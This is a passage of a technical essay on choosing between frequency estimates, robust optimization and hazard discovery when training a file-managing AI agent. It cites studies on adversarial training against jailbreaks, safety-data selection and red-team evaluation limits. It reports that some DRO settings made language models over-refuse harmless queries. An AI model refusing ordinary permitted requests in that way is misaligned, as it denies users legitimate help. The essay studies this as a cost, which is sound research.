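*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes solving the problem in rounds. The first round produces a minimax-regret policy. Each later round searches for the worst case among the scenarios that no earlier sampler used, while preserving the regret already achieved on the others. The paper proves that every round keeps the original guarantee and that the worst regret on the remaining scenarios does not increase. For the file agent, a later round could cover scratch folders and reduce the regret there to zero.

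The refinement does not change what the agent does in folders without clues. According to another theorem in the paper, the refined policy behaves like a Bayesian policy whose prior over scenarios comes from the minimax-regret problem. In folders without clues, this prior gives the hazard a probability of 1 in 1,000, because that is the frequency at which deleting and asking are equally good. This number depends only on the penalties, and here it is ten times the true frequency.

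### The size of the ambiguity set

The developer has to choose how large a set of distributions to guard against, from a single estimate to a full worst case. In experiments, the best size has often been smaller than theory suggests. For Zhai and colleagues' CVaR method, the guarantee for the worst group holds only if α is no larger than that group's share of the data. The smallest group in CelebA made up about 0.8% of the data, but worst-group accuracy was highest at α = 25%. At 25%, an example can count for at most 4 times its normal share, compared with 125 times at 0.8%.

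Moderate sets also worked best in a newer study of language models. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) applied DRO to adversarial training in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, using an ambiguity set based on KL divergence. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded least often when the set's radius was about 0.1, and more often at larger values. The researchers suggest that large sets put too much weight on a few examples.

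They also tried several ways of controlling how sharply the method reweights examples. Without DRO, attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time. In otherwise identical training with DRO, recomputing the strength of the reweighting at every step lowered the rate to 20.6%. With the strength fixed in advance, the rate in one setting was 53.6%, so badly tuned DRO did worse than no DRO.

DRO sometimes caused severe over-refusal. The table shows results for CAPO and CAT, two existing kinds of adversarial training, with and without DRO. The last column gives the equivalent number of harmless queries, out of 40, that the model handled properly.

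| Model and training | Strength of reweighting | Successful attacks: without / with DRO | Harmless queries: without / with DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 22.6% / 12.1% | 39 / 19 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 44.1% / 20.6% | 39 / 38 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 0% / 0.1% | 34 / 39 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Recomputed | 6.3% / 4.5% | 40 / 40 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% / 0% | 40 / 26 |

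The tests are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 39 to 19. On Llama 3, one reweighting strength caused no over-refusal, while another caused a loss of 14 queries. DRO therefore doesn't always make a model over-cautious, but the developer can't assume that a setting harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

A radius that works for one problem can also be far too large for another. A radius of 0.1 in KL divergence allows a hazard with an estimated frequency of 1 in 10,000 to have a true frequency as high as 2.3%. That is 23 times the file agent's threshold, so an agent without clues would always ask.

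*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists reduced average usefulness among the limitations of robust preference training. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give a formula that shows how this can happen. Suppose up to a share ρ of the preference labels might be the wrong way round. Training for the worst case then aims for a limited margin between the better and the worse answer:

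target margin = ln[(1 − ρ)/ρ]

The target is 4.6 when ρ is 1% and 1.4 when ρ is 20%. When ρ is 50% or more, the target is zero, so the model learns no preference between the two answers. In the experiments, moderate values of ρ helped and larger ones hurt.

Jian and Yang also ran one of the few direct tests of a change in frequencies. They sorted the data into six groups, which made up between 3% and 40% of training but had equal shares in the test. Reweighting towards the worst group, with no other protection, made almost no difference to accuracy on that group:

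| Model | Ordinary preference training | Worst-group reweighting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.4% | 83.4% |

Guarding instead against small changes to the prompts raised the Qwen figure to 80.4%, even though only the group frequencies had changed. That gain is only suggestive, because each method had three runs and results varied by up to about 2 points between runs. The groups were clusters of similar texts and the rarest went from 3% to 17%, so the test gives little evidence about hazards at 1 in 10,000.

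Defenders of robust methods can reply that these failures come from badly chosen sets. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) recommends building the set around a forecast and matching its radius to a high quantile of past forecast errors. At the 95% quantile, the training loss penalizes a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. A separate penalty on size keeps the radius from growing unnecessarily.

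A developer could do something similar with hazard frequencies after a few releases. If 95% of past hazards turned out to be at most 5 times as common as estimated, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 gives an upper bound of 1 in 2,000, and the file agent should delete. If the factor was 20, the upper bound is 1 in 500, and asking has the lower worst-case loss.

Robust methods can also sacrifice little normal performance when the uncertainty set is well chosen. In a military planning model, *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports an 18% improvement under adversarial conditions, most of it achieved by giving up less than 3% of normal performance. The plan did not change when the set's radius was below 0.2, and above 0.5 the gains fell sharply relative to the normal performance lost.

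### A limit on the worst case

A developer can use an estimate and still limit the damage if it is wrong. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise with two steps:

1. Find the lowest achievable worst-case loss, and allow only policies that exceed it by no more than a chosen amount.
2. Among those policies, pick the one with the lowest average loss under a best guess at the frequencies.

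In terms of rewards, this maximizes expected value subject to a floor on the worst case. An allowance of zero gives the minimax policy, and a large enough allowance gives the best policy for the estimate.

Suppose the file agent's developer estimates p at 1 in 10,000 but thinks it could be as high as 1 in 100. Always asking has the lowest worst-case loss, which is 1. If an agent has no clues and deletes in a share d of its tasks, its worst-case loss is 1 + 9d and its average loss at the estimated frequency is 1 − 0.9d. The table compares this agent with one that can see recent edits, always asks when a folder has one, and deletes some or all of the other folders.

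| Allowance above the minimax loss | Highest permitted loss | Loss at the estimate, no clues | Loss at the estimate, with recent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 4.1 | 5.1 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Without clues, accepting one more point of worst-case loss reduces the loss at the estimated frequency by only 0.1. When the agent can use recent edits as a clue, accepting 4.1 extra points is enough to allow the policy that is best at the estimated frequency, under which the agent asks only when it sees an edit. The compromise is therefore more useful when the agent has some evidence.

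A developer could apply the method without a special training algorithm by training several agents, each at a different assumed hazard frequency. The developer would then measure each agent's average loss on hazard episodes, a, and on ordinary episodes, b. The agent's loss at any hazard frequency p is pa + (1 − p)b. The developer would reject the agents whose loss is too high at the upper bound on the frequency, then pick the remaining agent with the lowest loss at the estimated frequency.

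The upper bound on p still matters. If p could be anything up to 100%, an agent that has no clues and deletes in a share d of its tasks has a worst-case loss of 1 + 999d. With an allowance of 1, the agent can then delete in only 0.1% of tasks, so it asks nearly every time.

### Choosing between an estimate, a range and a full worst case

For a hidden hazard, a rough estimate is better than a robust method when all plausible frequencies lie on the same side of the threshold. It can also be better when some lie above the threshold but are so unlikely that the mean stays below it.

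How rough the estimate can be depends on the distance to the threshold. Suppose the true frequency is within a factor k of the estimate about two times in three, and the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. The mean frequency is then higher than the estimate by a factor of

e^((ln k)²/2)

This is about 3.7 when k is 5 and 14 when k is 10. With an estimate of 1 in 10,000, deleting is better on average if k is below about 8.5. Above that, the developer should make the agent ask because of the mean frequency, not the worst case.

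A bounded range is more suitable when the developer can defend an upper limit but not the probabilities below it, for example after a long run of representative episodes without a hazard. It is also more suitable when a high loss would be unacceptable even if unlikely, such as when the developer could not survive a month of frequent bad deletions. If the developer also has a credible estimate, the Hodges–Lehmann compromise uses both the range and the estimate.

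Training against the full worst case works best when the hazard is visible, the agent has a safe action, and the grader is reliable. One policy can then do well in every scenario, so guarding against the worst frequency need not make the agent less useful, provided that training minimizes regret and continues after the worst scenario stops improving. When the hazard is hidden, training against the full worst case makes the agent ask almost every time, which is right only if p is above the threshold.

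## When is effort better spent on finding missing scenarios?

Weights, ambiguity sets and regret act only on scenarios that occur in training. Suppose the file agent trains on folders with notes, locks and links, but never on a folder whose backup is still running, where deletion would destroy the only complete copy. Even if the developer knew that this situation arises in exactly 1 of 1,000 tasks, there would be no episodes to weight, because the training share q is zero. Group DRO can't measure the loss of a group with no members, and a regret-based sampler can't select a scenario that the simulator never produces.

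The developer could still use the exact frequency to calculate how much is at stake, which is up to 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 per task. But the agent would not learn what to do from it. Its behavior depends on how it generalizes from the folders it has seen. It may have learned to be careful with anything that looks in use, or it may have learned that files with a backup are safe to delete, in which case a half-finished backup would make it more likely to delete the files.

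### How well safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which agents could carry out new tasks but no longer did so safely. It investigates whether better training would fix this or whether safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalize.

The theory covers an agent that steers a simple physical system, where the task specifies which deviations of the system matter most. It compares two controllers. One performs best on average under random noise, and the other, the safe controller, performs best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. The comparison is of how quickly each controller has to change as the task changes, measured by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task.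 If the constant is high, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so an agent that learns one learns little about the other.

In the simplest case, the system has a single state x, an action u and a disturbance w:

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + uₜ + d · wₜ

If the penalty for an action is u², their main theorem reduces to

Lip(safe) ≥ Lip(unsafe) / (6 · |a|)

When a is 0.05, the safe controller's constant is at least 3.3 times as high, and the ratio grows without limit as a approaches zero. When a is 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that the ratio is at least 0.83, which doesn't show that safety is harder. But in simulations, the estimated ratio was consistently above 1, even for systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

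The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Besides the linear system, they used a simulated quadcopter that had to reach a target position and a small language model (Llama 3.2 1B) that did office tasks in customer-management software. The language model's teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules in its instructions. The errors in the table measure the distance between the agent's actions and the teacher's, and can be compared only within the same setting.

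| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Withstands hostile pushes | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the customer software, the agents imitated both teachers about equally well on trained tasks. On new tasks, their error rose by about 9.5 points with the safe teacher and about 1.2 points with the other. More episodes of the same tasks would probably not have closed the gap. In a version of the linear experiment where the agent matched its teacher perfectly on every trained task, the error on new tasks was still 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the other.

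These errors don't measure harm, since an agent can differ from a safe teacher by being more cautious. The agents also learned only by imitation, and Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that learning from direct interaction may differ. But only the tasks were new. The quadcopter's forbidden zones, for instance, were in the same places as in training. Agents would presumably have even more trouble with a kind of hazard they had never encountered.

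### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Adding hazard episodes doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. They used different methods to select the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows how often attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded afterwards, averaged over the tasks.

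| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals only, balanced across kinds of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals chosen to fill the model's gaps | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the success rate of attacks. The researchers attribute this to noisy examples, and the third row supports that explanation, because keeping only refusals removed most of the increase. To fill gaps, their method compares the model's own answer to each harmful request with the reference refusal and picks the requests where the two differ most inside the model. This halved the attack success rate again on BeaverTails, even though the balanced examples already covered the recognized kinds of harm.

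A separate test isolates the effect of gaps. The researchers sorted harmful requests from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the requests the model had answered lowered attack success more than training on those it had refused. For the file agent, this suggests adding hazards it currently mishandles rather than more notes it already obeys.

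They also varied the share of safety data while training on mathematics problems. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced attack success, but raising the share further sometimes made attacks more successful. They suggest that the model may have overfitted because the examples covered too few kinds of risk, but they did not test this. The results also show that safety can generalize well, since about 1% of data from one collection protected the Llama model against attacks from three separate benchmarks. However, none of the models was an agent or was trained by reinforcement learning.

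### Searching for failures

A developer can find some gaps by searching for situations in which the agent fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. Failures of the finished agents were too rare to learn from, so the researchers used earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often. The search works as follows:

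1. Record the starting conditions and outcomes of episodes during training.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random and run the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. Repeat until the agent fails.

For the median car, random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, and the search took 5. For the median humanoid, random testing took 110,000 episodes to find a fall, and the search took 33. When the two methods were compared on each agent separately, the search reduced the number of episodes by a median factor of 198 for cars and 3,100 for humanoids. A random test would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the humanoid's entire training.

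The predictor also reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate failure rates. The researchers sampled risky conditions more often and corrected for this with importance weights. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These estimates assume that the frequencies of the starting conditions are known. A developer who doesn't know them can still search for failures, because a failure is worth fixing however often its starting conditions occur.

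For the file agent, a predictor trained on early checkpoints might rate deeply nested folders with dull names as risky. The developer could then generate thousands of folders and run the agent only on the ones rated riskiest. But Uesato and colleagues draw every starting condition from the environment's distribution, so if the simulated computer never runs backups, the search cannot find the failure that a running backup would cause. It can also miss failures that earlier versions of the agent did not share. The search is therefore good at finding where an agent mishandles known kinds of scenario, but much less useful for finding new kinds.

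### Deriving hazards from the task

New kinds of scenario have to come from outside the simulator. One source is systematic hazard analysis, in which people work backwards from the losses they want to prevent. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt an established engineering method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They first list the losses and the system states that could lead to them. They then divide the task into phases and, for each phase, consider four ways an action can be unsafe. The right-hand column applies these to the file agent.

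| How an action can be unsafe | Drone avoiding a tree | File agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when needed | Doesn't turn away | Doesn't ask about files that somebody needs |
| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | Swerves with no obstacle ahead | Deletes files although the disk has enough space |
| The timing or order is wrong | Turns too late | Deletes originals before the backup has finished |
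| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Turns too weakly | Keeps deleting after freeing enough space |

The third row produces the missing scenario without any data on how often it occurs. The next step is to test the agent under each suspected condition, add to its training the conditions where it fails, and repeat the analysis.

The researchers tried this on a simulated delivery drone. In 20 runs past a single tree without wind, the drone always reached its target, though it sometimes came closer to the tree than the rules allowed. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers concluded that training had included too little wind and added stages with increasing wind speeds. The study shows that the analysis can reveal a gap in training, but not how well further training closes it, because the researchers did not report how the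 retrained drone performed.

Senczyszyn and colleagues note that hazard analysis also relies on experts to define the phases by hand, and that nothing guarantees a complete list. A file agent's possible actions are more varied than a drone's, so its list is likely to be less complete. When a developer finds a new hazard, adding it to the training set together with a harmless version, as in the paired computer tasks described earlier, makes the agent less likely to simply learn to stop.

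### Estimating how much is missing

Neither kind of search shows how much remains to be found. A method that Good and Turing devised, and that *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) describes as perhaps the most used for this purpose, gives an estimate from the hazards already seen. Suppose a developer has 400 reports of hazards, sorts them into types, and finds that 12 reports are the only one of their type. The estimated probability that the next report will be of a new type is

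12 / 400 = 3%

To see why, imagine removing one of the 400 reports at random. The chance that its type appears nowhere among the other 399 is 12/400, so those 399 reports would have left the developer unprepared for it 3% of the time. More formally, if type i makes up a share rᵢ of all reports, the expected share of one-off types in n reports is

Σᵢ rᵢ · (1 − rᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the average probability of a new type after n − 1 reports. Using it for the probability after n reports adds an error of at most 1/n, or a quarter of a percentage point here. Chance adds a larger error, because a count of 12 typically varies by about 3.5, which moves the estimate by nearly a percentage point. Guarantees that hold for any distribution are looser. A bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) guarantees only that the true share exceeds its own average by no more than 8.7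 points in 95% of samples of this size.

The 3% is a share of hazard reports, not of tasks. If 1 in 10,000 tasks leads to a report, about 3 in a million lead to a report of a new type.

The estimate assumes that the reports are independent and representative of real use, which is rarely true for an agent with no deployment history. Suppose a developer generates 400 hazard episodes from ten templates. Each type then appears about 40 times, none appears only once, and the formula gives 0%. That result describes only the templates. Oversampling also lowers the estimate, because types that would have appeared once now appear several times. Reports from real users are better, but they omit harm that nobody noticed.

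The definition of a hazard type matters too. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and found that many prompts from differently named families looked nearly alike inside a language model. Counting family names would therefore overstate how much of the range of attacks a training set covers. After training on 100 prompts chosen to be as different as possible inside the model, the model refused 498 of 2,000 attacks, compared with 461 after training on 100 chosen at random. That gap could be chance, but the more varied prompts also did better at the five smaller training-set sizes and on a second benchmark. A useful rule for training is to count a hazard as new if the agent mishandles it despite being trained on the others.

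*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types that have appeared too few times to be handled reliably. This suits agent training because one example of a running backup is unlikely to teach the agent to wait.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Developers usually make such an estimate more than once. They test, look at the result and decide whether to continue, which makes them more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

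The method resembles a gambler who starts with 1 and bets before each test session that the chance of it revealing a new type of failure is below some tolerance, such as 10%. With moderate stakes, a session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and a session with one multiplies it by 0.55. As long as the true probability is 10% or more, the bets at best break even on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore strong evidence that the probability has dropped below 10%. At these stakes, that takes at least 62 sessions. The full method averages over many stakes and starting times, because early sessions reveal many new types and would ruin a gambler who started at once.

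The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 types. To confirm that fewer than 10% of sessions would show a new type, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average. With an automatic judge and spot checks, it needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

A tolerance of 10% is far too high for catastrophic hazards. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, even a gambler who bets the maximum gains only 0.01% per session, so the method needs at least 30,000 sessions in a row without a new type of failure.

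Li and colleagues also consider test tasks drawn from a different mix than real ones. They weight each new failure by p/q, the task's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in testing. The developer has to know this ratio for every task and keep it below a fixed limit. So to estimate what an oversampled test set is missing, the developer needs the deployment frequencies they were trying to avoid estimating.

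### What each investment is worth

A developer with limited time can compare these options by value of information, which is the amount that learning something is expected to save by improving a decision. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose the developer gives a 90% chance to p = 0.0001 and a 10% chance to p = 0.005 for a hidden hazard. The mean is 0.00059, which is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so an agent without clues should delete, with an expected loss of 0.59 per task. A developer who learned p exactly would let the agent delete at the lower value and make it ask at the higher one. The expected loss would then be

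0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

Knowing the frequency is therefore worth 0.59 − 0.19 = 0.40 per task. Suppose also that a backup is running in 1 of 1,000 tasks and the agent always deletes the files in those tasks. This adds an average loss of 1 per task, so training that removes 80% of the harm saves 0.80 per task.

| Investment | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|---|
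| Learn p exactly | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Count hazards in 1,000 representative tasks | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Give the agent a check that reveals the hidden hazard and costs 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Train on running backups | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Under the rule in the second row, the agent should ask when the 1,000 tasks contain two or more hazards. This rough count is worth nearly as much as knowing the frequency exactly, because the two candidate frequencies are so far apart. The check is worth more than either and, like the access log earlier, makes further work on the frequency pointless. Even an imperfect clue makes knowing the frequency less valuable. If the agent can see recent edits, with the same invented reliability as before, learning p exactly saves only about 0.15.

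Several changes to the assumptions would put the frequency ahead of the missing scenario:

- The running backups occur in fewer than 1 of 2,000 tasks.
- Training removes less than 40% of the harm, which is plausible if the agent meets backups in tasks unlike those it trained on.
- The developer doesn't yet know about the backups, and a search has less than a 50% chance of finding them.
- The higher candidate for p is 0.0091 instead of 0.005. The mean is then right at the threshold, and knowing p is worth 0.81.
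- Finding and training on the missing scenario takes more than about twice as much work as measuring the frequency.

If the higher candidate for p were below 1 in 1,000, however, knowing p would not help an agent without clues, because it should delete whichever value was correct.

Knowing a hazard's frequency can never reduce the loss by more than 1 per task, because the developer can always make the agent ask, at a loss of 1. The loss from a hazard that nobody has thought of has no such limit, because the developer doesn't know that the agent should ask. If the backups occurred in 1 of 100 tasks, the loss would be 10.

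But a long record of real use can reverse the conclusion. At one report per 10,000 tasks, 400 reports represent about 4 million tasks. A hazard that occurs in 1 of 1,000 tasks would have appeared about 4,000 times, so it could remain unknown only if nobody noticed the harm. If new types of hazard occur in 3 of every million tasks, removing all of their harm would save only 0.003 per task at the usual severity. To match the 0.40, they would have to be over a hundred times as severe as a bad deletion. Searching for missing scenarios is therefore most valuable before release, after the agent gains new abilities, or where harm is hard to detect. Refining a frequency becomes relatively more valuable once the agent has a long and reliable record.

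Measuring also takes more effort when the threshold is lower. If a bad deletion were as bad as a million interruptions, the threshold would be 1 in a million, and a useful count would need millions of representative tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the harm rate below which a test set of a given size is too small to provide adequate evidence of safety. An audit of eight evaluation suites found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. Measuring the frequency of the most severe hazards before release may therefore be impossible, however useful it would be.

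### Testing whether the frequency matters

Before spending anything on a better estimate, a developer can test whether it would change the agent. The test needs only a plausible range for the frequency, here 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200:

1. Train one agent with weights for the low end of the range and one with weights for the high end, starting from the same model.
2. Train a third agent at the low end with a different random seed.
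3. Run all three on the same test tasks, including tasks with hazards, harmless tasks and harmless tasks that look dangerous.
4. Compare how often the low and high agents act differently with how often the two low agents do.

The third agent is needed because training is partly random. If the two low agents disagree on 2% of tasks, and the low and high agents disagree on 2.5%, the frequency hardly matters. If full training runs are too expensive, the developer can use a smaller model or calculate the best action directly in a simple simulation.

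For the file agent, whether the estimate is worth refining depends on what the agent can observe. If it sees only recent edits, the low and high agents should both ask about folders with a recent edit. For the other folders, about 96% of the total, the low agent should delete and the high agent should ask, so the estimate is worth refining. If both agents can consult the access log, both should check it every time, and the developer can stop refining the estimate.

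The remedy also depends on the type of disagreement. If the agents treat folders with a "do not delete" note differently, one of them has probably not learned to recognize the note and needs more or better examples. A more accurate frequency wouldn't fix this, because the correct action is the same at both ends of the frequency range.

In principle, the developer needs to test only the two ends of the range. The average loss of a fixed policy changes linearly with p, so a policy that beats every alternative at both ends also beats them everywhere in between. With several uncertain hazards, the developer has to test every combination of low and high values, or 8 combinations for three hazards and 1,024 for ten. Trained agents are only approximately optimal, so a run in the middle of the range is a sensible extra check.

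The agents can agree and still both be unsafe. If neither has trained on a scenario with a running backup, both may delete the files, and the test will show no difference. The developer should include newly discovered hazards in the test tasks even before adding them to training. If both agents fail on a new hazard, the next step is to train on it.
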